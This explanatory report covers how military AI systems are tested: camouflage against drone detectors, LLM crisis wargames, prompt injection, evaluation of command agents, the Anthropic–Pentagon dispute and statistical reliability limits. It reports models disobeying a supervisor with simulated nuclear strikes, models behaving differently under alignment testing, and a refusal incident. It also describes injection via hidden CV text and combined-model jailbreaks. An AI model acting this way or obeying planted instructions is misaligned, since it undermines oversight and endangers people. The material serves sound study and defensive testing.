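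The evidence supports only part of this reply. The camouflage study found that one pattern can affect several detectors, so an enemy may not need the exact model. But Shrestha and colleagues found that a decal designed for every vehicle was much weaker than one fitted to a single picture. On the same 24 pictures, the general decal made the model lose 3% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal, while printable decals fitted to each picture made it lose 26%. Real drones view a vehicle from many heights and angles, so a pattern that defeats one drone in a fleet may fail against the next.

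Vandenburgh uses an idea from philosophy that helps to show what the two sides disagree about. A belief is "safe" if it could not easily have been wrong. Someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock has a true belief, but not a safe one, because a minute later they would have read the wrong time. Whether a detector's answer is safe in this sense depends on which changes could easily happen. Nobody is likely to put an adversarial pattern on a farm tractor, but an opponent near a front line has a reason to try, and captured equipment may make it easier.

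A risk owner might try to settle the matter by weighting the two kinds of error. If a share *a* of vehicles carries a working pattern, the overall error is

(1 − a) · ordinary error + a · error under attack.

With an ordinary error of 6% and an error under attack of 50%, the total error is 8.2% when one vehicle in 20 carries the pattern and 28% when half of them do. Past missions can provide a value for *a*, but the enemy controls its future value and will raise it after learning that the pattern works. Robust error doesn't depend on *a* because it is calculated as if every vehicle were subject to the worst attack within the budget, but it may be far too pessimistic for an ordinary day. Keeping a detector's weaknesses secret may delay the rise in *a*, but it can also leave the operator unaware of them.

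## Language models and agents in command work

A large language model takes in text and returns text, whereas the tank detector takes in a picture and returns one of two labels. A headquarters can therefore ask the model to summarise reports, compare courses of action or draft an order. Engineers train it on a vast amount of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To answer a question, it calculates a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

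The detector's error rate held only for pictures from a known source. An army can list the seasons, heights and cameras its detector will be used with, but a staff officer using a language model for command work can type anything. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) points out that there is no well-defined population of all possible prompts (the texts that users give a model) from which to draw a sample.

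There is also no single correct plan for defending a river crossing, so test designers grade plans against checklists. For *WARBENCH* (2026), three experts in military law broke legal principles down into checklist items, and a second language model checks each plan against those items. *MA-Bench* (2026) grades operational planning against criteria that each cite American joint doctrine, and gives no credit for fluent prose. A high score shows that a plan follows the law or the doctrine, but not that it would work. For COA-GPT, an earlier planning system, the designers instead judged plans by the results of simulated battles, so a plan could pass one kind of test and fail the other.

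A language model's answers to the same prompt can also vary. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. Engineers can still estimate how often the answers to one prompt fail a checklist, but they have no sound way to generalise from the prompts they tried to the ones officers will write.

### The same question, asked again

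The first well-known experiments were wargames. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises one by Rivera and others, in which five models each played eight nations through a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 set actions. Every model escalated at first, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in when they escalated. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar results from a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some of which disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes.

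Choices from a fixed list of actions are easy to count, but staff officers usually ask for advice in free text. Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, let models answer freely and scored how much their answers differed in meaning. For most of the models, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning, even at temperature zero, could alter the advice more than random sampling did. Some of the recommended courses of action had little or nothing in common. An officer who runs the same prompt five times will therefore see some of the variation but miss the part that comes from the prompt's wording.

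*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the data company Scale AI, is the largest recent test. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

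All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and at least four agreed on 67%. This means the inconsistency was uneven. If a model gave its most common answer about 84.5% of the time on every prompt, all five answers would agree on 43% of prompts, but at least four would agree on about 83%. The actual figure was 67% because answers were nearly fixed for some prompts and close to evenly split for others, though some of the unevenness may be between models. An officer needs to know which kind of question they are asking, and could not learn this from a single consistency score.

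The choice of model affected the answers as much as repetition did. The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Google's Gemini had the highest share of answers with no escalation (58%) but also the highest share with nuclear use (1.9%). An average level of aggression would hide that combination. In escalation scenarios, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly, but no pair did in scenarios about whether a state should acquire nuclear weapons. Results from one area of policy are therefore weak evidence of how two models will compare in another.

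Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. This may be a sensible response to the country's position or a bias learned from the training text, and Jensen and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their study design. Three models also chose nuclear options more often when the prompt included statements that the state's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. A worried staff officer might well include such statements in a real request.

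These figures may not predict the advice that models would give in a real headquarters. The researchers shuffled the order of the options on every run, so some of the disagreement may reflect a model's preference for the first or last option. The test also used multiple-choice questions, which staff rarely ask. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were no longer the strongest available when the study appeared. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tested three models in a simulated crisis, notes that such results may not apply to models that armed forces have tuned for their own use and outsiders cannot examine.

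Average results across many simulated games can be much steadier than a model's individual answers. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, the experimental conditions still affected whether war broke out when the researcher removed any one model from the data. An analyst can therefore learn from hundreds of simulated games that a condition makes war more likely, but still be unable to predict what the model will recommend in a particular case.

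Each result is specific to the settings used. According to *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), simulated decisions may depend on the prompt, the documents the system retrieves, the sampling settings and the version of the model. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that models' judgements also change when researchers test whether they behave as intended. If so, an army could hold every setting fixed and still measure behaviour that it will not see in service.

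### Orders and documents in one stream

When an officer sends a request to a language-model assistant at a headquarters, the software joins the request and the documents needed to answer it into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. Developers can label one part "instructions" and another "document", but the labels are also tokens, and nothing in the model guarantees that it will follow only the part labelled "instructions". If an enemy writes a sentence worded as an instruction into a document, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

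In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains prompt injection by comparison with databases. The NCSC published the article in December 2025. SQL is the language in which programs give commands to databases, and for years attackers could type a command into a web form and have the database carry it out. Programmers solved this by sending the user's text separately, in a form that the database never treats as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation between commands and other text. In the article's example, a job applicant hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the CV for interview.

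In the NCSC article, David C writes that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection completely, the way programmers can prevent SQL injection. He advises security teams and risk owners to treat it as a residual risk that no product can remove, and to beware of suppliers who claim to stop it. This is an expert judgement about how current language models work, without a formal proof, and a different kind of model might be able to enforce a separation between instructions and data. But for an army choosing among today's models, the limit is close to fundamental in practice, because a better model of the same kind would still read everything as one stream.

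Defences can make attacks less likely to succeed. Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, mark outside text more clearly, or look for attempted attacks. Blocking known phrases works poorly because an attacker can reword them endlessly. An opponent can also try many times. If a planted instruction worked only once in 1,000 times and an enemy scattered 5,000 such instructions through material the system would read, the chance of at least one success would be over 99%, assuming the attempts were independent.

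David C therefore advises designers to limit the damage with ordinary software that restricts what the system can do, whatever the model outputs. One simple rule is that a model reading text from a party should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, an assistant that reads intercepted enemy messages could not send orders or change a map. The rule is sound but makes an assistant less useful in command work, where much of its value lies in combining untrusted reports with access to friendly systems. It also does not stop an assistant without tools from writing a misleading summary that a commander believes. The NCSC article accepts that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use of a language model.

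### What a tester of command agents must support

Planted instructions are more dangerous when the model can act. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with memory and tools such as databases, sensors or messaging systems, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. In June 2026 the US defence department launched Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

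Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) ask in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* whether testers could keep such a promise. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. The practices rest on eight assumptions, including that repeated trials come from a stable process, that evidence stays valid until someone declares a change, and that tests of a system's parts indicate how the whole will behave. Richard and colleagues conclude that agents weaken all eight. An army may therefore have a clear claim and plenty of test data, but a poor argument that the data support the claim.

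They propose ten narrower claims in place of a general assurance that the system works. The table paraphrases each claim and gives an example of a failure. Some of the examples come from their scenarios.

| Claim | What a tester must be able to show | A failure in a headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded mission envelope | The agent suits a stated role in a stated context. | Staff use a tool for planning supplies to choose targets. |
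| Correctness along the path | Testers can recognise a bad plan even if the final answer looks acceptable. | A neat plan relies on a database search that failed. |
| Executable constraints | Software checks the most serious actions against written rules before the agent takes them. | The agent reassigns a unit without authority. |
| Discrimination | Testers can tell a change in behaviour from normal variation. | Two staffs get different plans and nobody knows if that is usual. |
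| Diagnosis | Testers can find what caused a change and judge whether it was justified. | A misread order looks like a response to new intelligence. |
| Correction | A correction reaches everything that depends on the old information, in time. | A withdrawn report survives in a summary. |
| Composition | Tests of the assembled system confirm what tests of each agent showed. | Three valid partial plans assume different positions for the same unit. |
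| Interfaces | Testers can observe what the agents pass to one another. | A summary drops a condition from the commander's order. |
| Attribution and propagation | Testers can trace a failure to its source and describe how errors spread. | A guess becomes a fact after three agents repeat it. |
| Emergence | Testers can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group. | The agents settle on a priority that nobody set. |

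Errors build up when an agent works through a task in many steps. If it takes 20 steps and each has an independent 2% chance of going wrong, about a third of its runs will contain an error. In practice, the steps are not independent, because each output becomes part of the next input. Testers therefore cannot calculate the failure rate of a long task from tests of single steps, and have to examine many whole runs.

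Reading all those runs takes time, so testers often have another language model grade them. Richard and colleagues regard such judges as useful for exploring and sorting results, but not yet for certifying a system. In the first benchmark of judges for agents' runs, no judge did well on every type of task. Another study they cite changed an agent's recorded reasoning but not its actions, which raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. These results are also a reason for caution about scores from *WARBENCH*, although its designers report that experts' checklists improve the grading.

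An agent's memory can change its behaviour in ways that ordinary version control does not detect. Suppose an agent maintains a picture of the ships around a naval force and passes it from one watch to the next, mixing its own inferences with what the sensors observed. After a month, the agent may behave differently from the one that passed the test, though nobody has changed the software or the model. Richard and colleagues suggest regularly replaying live inputs through a frozen copy of the approved system and comparing the results. They would also set a condition under which test evidence expires and make someone responsible for the uncertainty that remains.

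Testing agents individually does not establish that they are safe in combination. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker who used two models together obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time, although each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The attacker chose the combination deliberately, so the figure does not estimate the failure rate of a military system.

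Richard and colleagues mostly deduced the problems from the properties of agents and the descriptions of test methods. They did not test a command system themselves, and they saw no classified programmes, which may have solved some of these problems. Many of the remedies they list are recent proposals that nobody has tried in command work. They also do not address whether a human supervisor could catch the failures, which depends partly on how far users rely on the system's advice.

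### Why a road is easier to describe than a campaign

The first of the ten claims, a bounded mission envelope, is based on the operational design domain (ODD) used in automated driving. A carmaker can sample scenarios within declared limits, such as motorways in daylight below a certain speed, and say how much of the domain its tests covered. Richard and colleagues want an equivalent for command agents, so that testers trust an agent only for a stated role, such as giving advice or coordinating units, and under stated assumptions.

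They see two obstacles to copying the method. Weather, types of road and speeds are fairly easy to list in advance, but the conditions of a military operation are not. Command also involves an opponent, who has good reason to break the assumptions of the agent's designers.

The significance of an action is also hard to capture in a list. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that proposes two reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit between rear areas, and the other removes the unit that screens the main attacking force, an hour before the attack. A standard test method would put both in the category "reassign a unit" and test one example. The two moves differ in significance because of the commander's plan and the timing, so a description of the envelope would have to include both. It would also have to say who may authorise each move, because an agent can do whatever its tools allow,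 whether or not a commander has authorised it.

The boundary can also move after the test. An agent may choose new sources of information, and staff may connect it to new tools or to an ally's agents, whereas a car keeps roughly the same sensors and controls. When another country's system is connected, it operates under that country's rules of engagement and chain of authority, and the list of connections that the testers approved is out of date.

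An army can still set a narrow operating envelope for an agent. It could, for example, approve the agent only to estimate a brigade's fuel needs from three named databases, with no power to send messages. Software can enforce much of that, and could also block any order that moves a screening unit until an officer approves it. But such rules cover only dangers that somebody thought of, and an instruction like "support the main attack" is too vague for software to check. The rules also cover less of an agent's behaviour as it gets more freedom to plan.

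### Whether the models are reliable enough for weapons

In 2026 a public dispute arose over a developer's judgement of its own model's limits. In July 2025 the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions on the department's use of its model, Claude, but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

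On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the second restriction in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's frontier systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to improve reliability, and that the department had not accepted.

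A developer has evidence about its models that outsiders lack. Amodei had told the department in an email that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The public statement gives no failure rate, test or required level of reliability. A risk owner could take it as a warning but could not use it to decide whether a later model was reliable enough.

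Hegseth replied on 27 February that the department must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose", and accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. His reply addressed who decides how the models are used, but not the claim about reliability. Three days earlier, in a meeting with Anthropic, he had called the company's concerns "understandable" and said that other suppliers had never raised them, which does not show that those suppliers' models are reliable enough.

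Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said it did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate "without human involvement". The department and Anthropic may have meant different things. Anthropic's restriction, as Amodei described it, covered weapons that select and engage targets with no human in the loop. The department's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (CRS) explains that a commander can exercise this judgment by deciding to deploy a weapon that then chooses its own targets. Such a weapon would involve a human and still fall under Anthropic's restriction. In April 2026 the CRS said that the department was not publicly known to use any frontier model in an autonomous weapon.

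The department soon cited the unreliability of AI models in its own case against Anthropic. To justify designating the company a supply-chain risk, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in March that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation", that Claude could drift as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the department would be operating a "black box" controlled by a hostile party. Government lawyers later described AI models as "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

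In August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected much of this in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Undisputed evidence showed that a deployed Claude model does not change by itself, that Anthropic cannot access or alter it, and that the department and its cloud suppliers test each new model before use. The department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. An agent built on such a model can still drift through its memory and tools, but in a closed military network the department and its contractors control those.

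In September a federal appeals court upheld a separate exclusion of Anthropic, under a law that can be applied even when a supplier has no hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the court found it reasonable for the department to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The California court had noted that one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial version of Claude, not the version for national security customers.

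Anthropic said it feared that a model would act wrongly, while the department said it feared that a model would fail to act. An army needs to know how often each happens, because making a model decline more harmful requests may also make it decline more legitimate ones. Neither side gave a figure for either in its public statements. The department told MeriTalk that it had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

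## What testing can establish

Anthropic and the US defence department argued about reliability without publishing a failure rate. Measuring one requires running trials and counting the failures. The tank detector misses 10 tanks in 100, so a long test will almost certainly include some misses. For a more serious mistake, such as flagging a marked ambulance as a tank, an army may accept only a test with no failures, and it then needs to know how much that result proves.

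### Trials without a failure

Let *p* be the probability that the detector flags an ambulance on one pass. If the passes are independent, the probability of *n* passes without a flag is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

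p ≈ 3/n.

A run of 299 passes without a false alarm supports the claim that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 100, and about 30,000 such passes support a claim of below 1 in 10,000. If the detector flags one ambulance during the test, testers need 473 passes to support the 1 in 100 claim. On the road where one vehicle in 100 was a tank, the false-alarm rate had to fall to about 0.1%, and testers would need about 3,000 civilian vehicles without a false alarm to support that figure.

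The 95% confidence level describes the test, not the detector. A detector that flags one ambulance in 100 would pass a test of 299 trials about 5% of the time. If a supplier separately tests 20 versions with that failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%, and a buyer who sees only the passing version's record will draw the wrong conclusion.

The claim also fails if the trials are not independent. Suppose testers film 100 passes, count 300 frames from each as separate trials, and report a rate below 1 in 10,000. Frames a fraction of a second apart show the same ambulance in the same light. If the detector treats all 300 alike, the testers have only 100 trials and an upper bound of 3%. If frames from the same pass are only weakly correlated, at 0.1, a standard approximation is to divide the number of frames by 1 + 299 × 0.1, or about 31. This gives roughly 970 effective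 trials and an upper bound of about 0.3%, which is 30 times the claimed rate.

Test conditions must also match the conditions of use. If no kind of picture is more than K times as common in use as in the test, and the correct labels stay the same, the failure rate in use is at most K times the rate in the test. Suppose snowy pictures make up 5% of the test and 50% of the pictures in use, so that K is 10. At 95% confidence, 299 trials without a failure then show only that the failure rate in use is below 1 in 10, instead of below 1 in 100. If the test contained no snowy pictures, this method gives no bound.

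Retraining the detector restarts the count, because the clean passes belong to the old model.

### Why very high dependability is out of reach

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that nobody can show that some dependability requirements have been met, even where engineers might be able to meet them. They were responding to requirements that certain safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours, as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). By the 3/n rule, one copy of such a system would have to run for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure to show that it met the requirement. A thousand copies running together would need about 340 years.

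A clean test record is also weak evidence that an equally long run of future trials will be clean. If testers start by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after *n* clean trials the probability of another *n* clean trials is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is just over one half. Under that assumption, a detector that has passed 1,000 ambulances without a mistake has only about an even chance of doing the same with the next 1,000.

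Adding a second detector does not avoid the problem. If two detectors each wrongly flag one ambulance in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will flag the same ambulance once in a million passes. If the second detector repeats a tenth of the first one's errors, both will flag the same ambulance once in 10,000 passes. Testers would need about 3 million passes to show the lower rate without assuming independence.

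A large fleet can need a very low failure rate, even if an army may not require one as low as one in a billion. At a rate of one mistake per 10,000 vehicles, fifty drones that together pass 25,000 civilian vehicles a day would make two or three mistakes a day. To keep the expected number to one a year, the rate would have to be about one in 9 million, and a test to support that rate would take about 27 million passes without a mistake.

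In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Three ways to claim more

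Prior evidence can reduce the number of new trials needed. If an earlier version made 2,700 clean passes and those passes are fully relevant, another 300 bring the total to 3,000, which supports a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Relevance is hard to justify, however, because retraining can change a model's answers on any input. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Dstl, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require such a figure, and a developer who only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

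**Simulation** can supply 30,000 passes overnight, including ones too dangerous to fly, but the 3/n rule then bounds the failure rate only in the simulated world. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that a real-world feature missing from the simulation can matter a great deal to a learned model, even if people would consider it irrelevant. Like Dstl, it favours running the actual software on the intended processor. As one remedy, it describes a series of simulators, with the more realistic ones used to check the simplifications in the less realistic ones. The series must still be checked against live flights, and no validation method covers conditions for which there are no live data and behaviour may change abruptly.

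Safeguards outside the model lower the standard that the model itself must meet in testing. Suppose a separate check compares every flag with the known positions of ambulances. If the detector flags fewer than 1 ambulance in 100, and the check lets through fewer than 1 in 100 of those flags, the combined rate is below 1 in 10,000. Testing each part in 299 trials without a failure gives 95% confidence in that part's rate, but only at least 90% confidence in the combined rate, because either test could mislead.

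Testing the check requires false flags. A detector that wrongly flags one ambulance in 100 would need about 30,000 passes to produce 299 false flags. Testers can insert them by hand instead, but the claim then depends on whether the inserted flags resemble the detector's real mistakes.

### Mapping performance across conditions

Engineers can test the detector across a range of conditions to identify those under which it fails. An operator cannot learn this from a single failure rate for the whole deployment.

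Testers begin by choosing the factors that might affect the system's performance. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) treats the possible tests of an AI system as infinite and proposes grouping them into scenarios. An expert suggests why a condition makes failures more likely, and the team checks that explanation against data and simulations. The team can then group conditions that share a cause. Fog and smoke, for example, may both hide a tank by reducing contrast. The agency also wants a risk assessment for untested scenarios.

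Suppose the engineers choose five factors with four levels each. Testing every combination would take 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 tests. The 16 tests below cover every pair of levels from any two factors. The camera angle is measured from the vertical.

| Test | Height | Light | Ground | Camera angle | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 m | Noon sun | Grass | 0° | None |
| 2 | 100 m | Overcast | Sand | 40° | Smoke |
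| 3 | 100 m | Low sun | Mud | 60° | Net |
| 4 | 100 m | Dusk | Snow | 20° | Branches |
| 5 | 200 m | Noon sun | Sand | 20° | Net |
| 6 | 200 m | Overcast | Grass | 60° | Branches |
| 7 | 200 m | Low sun | Snow | 40° | None |
| 8 | 200 m | Dusk | Mud | 0° | Smoke |
| 9 | 400 m | Noon sun | Mud | 40° | Branches |
| 10 | 400 m | Overcast | Snow | 0° | Net |
| 11 | 400 m | Low sun | Grass | 20° | Smoke |
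| 12 | 400 m | Dusk | Sand | 60° | None |
| 13 | 800 m | Noon sun | Snow | 60° | Smoke |
| 14 | 800 m | Overcast | Mud | 20° | None |
| 15 | 800 m | Low sun | Sand | 0° | Branches |
| 16 | 800 m | Dusk | Grass | 40° | Net |

Five factors form 10 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, so there are 160 combinations to cover. Each test covers 10 of them, so at least 16 tests are needed. This design uses 16 and covers each combination exactly once.

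The engineers then fit a performance surface, which is a formula that predicts performance from the conditions. Let *d* be the share of tanks that the detector finds and *s* be 1 on snow and 0 elsewhere. With the other factors held fixed, the fitted surface might be

ln(d / (1 − d)) = 2.94 − 0.62 · log₂(height / 100 m) − s.

On bare ground, the surface predicts that the detector finds 95% of tanks from 100 metres and 75% from 800 metres. If the army requires 85%, predicted detection falls to that level at about 385 metres on bare ground and about 125 metres on snow. Those heights could go into the ODD. Because the surface is an estimate, a careful team would mark the boundary where the lower end of the confidence interval falls below 85%, which gives lower heights. It would then fly more tests near the boundary, where another result is most likely to move it.

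### What pairwise coverage misses

Suppose the detector fails whenever a tank stands under a net on snow at dusk. The 16 tests include every pair of these conditions but never all three together, so the detector could pass every test and still fail in 16 of the 1,024 combinations. The tests cover only 160 of the 640 possible triples of conditions, and covering them all would take at least 64 tests.

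The 16 tests also cannot separate the effect of a combination from the effects of single factors. If the engineers treat each level as a category, a surface with an average and a separate effect for each factor has 16 parameters, one for the average and three for each of the five factors. Fitting them uses all 16 results, so the engineers could not detect, for example, that a net matters only on snow.

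Tests can also cover a condition without measuring the detector's failure rate in it. To show that the detector misses fewer than 10% of tanks in one combination, testers need 29 independent pictures without a miss. That makes 464 pictures for the 16 tests and nearly 30,000 for all 1,024 combinations.

Both the fitted surface and the choice of levels assume that performance changes smoothly between the tested points. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that learned models often break this assumption. Engineers know from physics that an aircraft's behaviour will change abruptly near the speed of sound, but usually no theory predicts where a learned model's behaviour will change abruptly. Its failures may be scattered across the range of conditions instead of lying at the edges. Standard test designs therefore tend to make such systems look more predictable than they are and to miss the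 worst cases. The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, and searching for the worst case by using the result of each test to choose the next.

### Degraded pictures, attacks and proofs

Engineers can test a detector under many conditions without flying. They add blur, haze or sensor noise to stored pictures with known labels and run the detector again. If it finds 90 of 100 tanks in the clean pictures and 72 in the blurred ones, the blur caused the loss, because nothing else changed. This is stronger evidence about cause than Maven's move from Afghanistan to the Philippines, where the background and the objects changed together, but weaker evidence about how the detector will perform in the field. Software that simulates snow by whitening the ground does not bury a tank's tracks, so a detector may cope with simulated snow and still fail in real snow.

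An adversarial stress test searches for a change to the picture that makes the detector fail, instead of applying a change chosen in advance. Each success proves that a change within the limits set for the attacker can cause an error. A better search might find more errors, so the test gives only a lower bound on robust error, the share of the tested pictures on which some allowed change causes a mistake. The test is also weak evidence of whether an enemy could produce the change outdoors, where digital patches have often failed.

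Formal verification instead proves that no change within the budget can succeed. Suppose a tiny network takes engine heat *x* as input, calculates *h* = max(0, *x* − 50), and returns "tank" if 2*h* − 5 is positive. For any reading between 57 and 63 degrees, *h* lies between 7 and 13, so 2*h* − 5 lies between 9 and 21 and is always positive. This proves that the network returns "tank" for all of the infinitely many readings in that range, without sampling any of them.

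Larger networks make this harder. Suppose a network subtracts max(0, x − 51) from max(0, x − 50). Over the same range the result is always 1, but a verifier that tracks each part separately can establish only that the result lies between −5 and 7, so it cannot rule out a negative result. An exact verifier avoids this by treating each unit being at zero or above zero as separate cases. With 10 units there are up to 1,024 combinations, and with 10,000 units the maximum number of combinations has more than 3,000 digits. Practical tools rule out most of them without examining them. The Department of Defense guidebook cites a tool that verified safety properties of a network of 10,000 units in 2018. Later tools have handled larger networks, but the guidebook describes a network of 10,000 units as orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model.

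A proof needs a precisely written property. Nobody can define a tank in terms of pixels, so verifiers usually prove that the system's answer stays the same under small changes to a particular picture. Such a proof does not cover pictures that have yet to be taken, and if the original answer was wrong, it shows only that the answer stays wrong under those changes. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, whereas a drone's processor rounds its numbers. A proof about the full model does not carry over to a quantised version, which stores its numbers at lower precision.

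Together, the two methods can put lower and upper bounds on robust error. Suppose the detector is wrong about 12 of 200 unaltered pictures, an attack defeats it on another 58, and a verifier proves 90 safe, leaving 40 unresolved. For these pictures and this budget, robust error is between 70 and 110 out of 200, or 35% to 55%. More computing time may narrow the range.

A model's performance on one kind of test is a poor guide to its performance on others. In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) compared more than 500 models on five properties: ordinary accuracy, accuracy after the input data shift, resistance to deliberate attack, calibration (whether stated confidence matches how often the model is right) and recognition of unfamiliar inputs. With a few exceptions, the five were largely independent. More training data,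 combining several models, and starting from a large pre-trained model improved the overall score. That score is a plain average, so a model with 0.95 on four properties and 0.2 on resistance to attack still gets 0.8. Armed forces that expect an enemy to attack their models therefore need to see the five scores separately.

### Open test tools

Programmes that each build their own test software waste effort and produce results that are hard to compare. The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a set of shared tools from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), is meant to fix this. *CDAO JATIC*, by Kitware, which builds two of the tools, describes the earlier situation as fragmented, with little guarantee that one programme's tools would work with another's.

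A common interface called MAITE connects the parts. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *MAITE's Vision for Interoperability in AI Test and Evaluation* explains that testers can usually run a chosen model on a dataset altered in a particular way and score it by the measures they want, but somebody has to write code to make the components work together. With a shared interface, a tester could replace the tank detector with a competitor's and repeat the same test.

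OpenTeams documents tools for checking data, altering pictures and explaining a model's answers. NRTK's *JATIC Interoperability* explains how the altered pictures feed into MAITE. HEART, which IBM built with the JATIC programme, adapts an existing library of attacks to military uses such as drones and surveillance, according to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*. The CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) also lists a tool for finding wrong labels and one that writes test reports as slides.

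| Tool | What it does | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| DataEval | Finds duplicates and outliers, and compares operational data with training data | Whether the correct labels have changed, as with captured tanks |
| RealLabel | Uses models' answers to find probable labelling errors | Errors that the models share with the people who labelled the pictures |
| NRTK | Makes realistic alterations to pictures | Conditions that the alterations do not reproduce |
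| HEART | Runs adversarial attacks | Attacks that the library does not contain |
| XAITK | Shows which parts of a picture influenced an answer | Whether the model will rely on the same parts elsewhere |

The documentation describes what the tools do and is not evidence that their results predict performance in the field. Checking that would require comparing the tools' scores with later failures in service. The tools help mainly by making tests easier to repeat, which matters because every retrained model has to be tested again.

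### American guidance and its gaps

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) explains that in American practice, developmental testing checks a system against its contract, while operational testing measures whether representative users can accomplish a mission with it in the planned environment. The guidebook covers developmental testing. Britain sets its verification duties in JSP 936.

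The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational testing to use a dataset that shares no examples with the training data and includes both familiar and unfamiliar examples. The developers must never see this dataset, so that a supplier cannot choose the version of the model that happens to pass. Programmes must also test the model as part of the whole system, specify in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding, and promptly detect changes in the incoming data.

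The manual mainly covers models trained from labelled examples, such as the tank detector. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, until test procedures for them mature. It therefore does not cover the language models and agents that headquarters now use.

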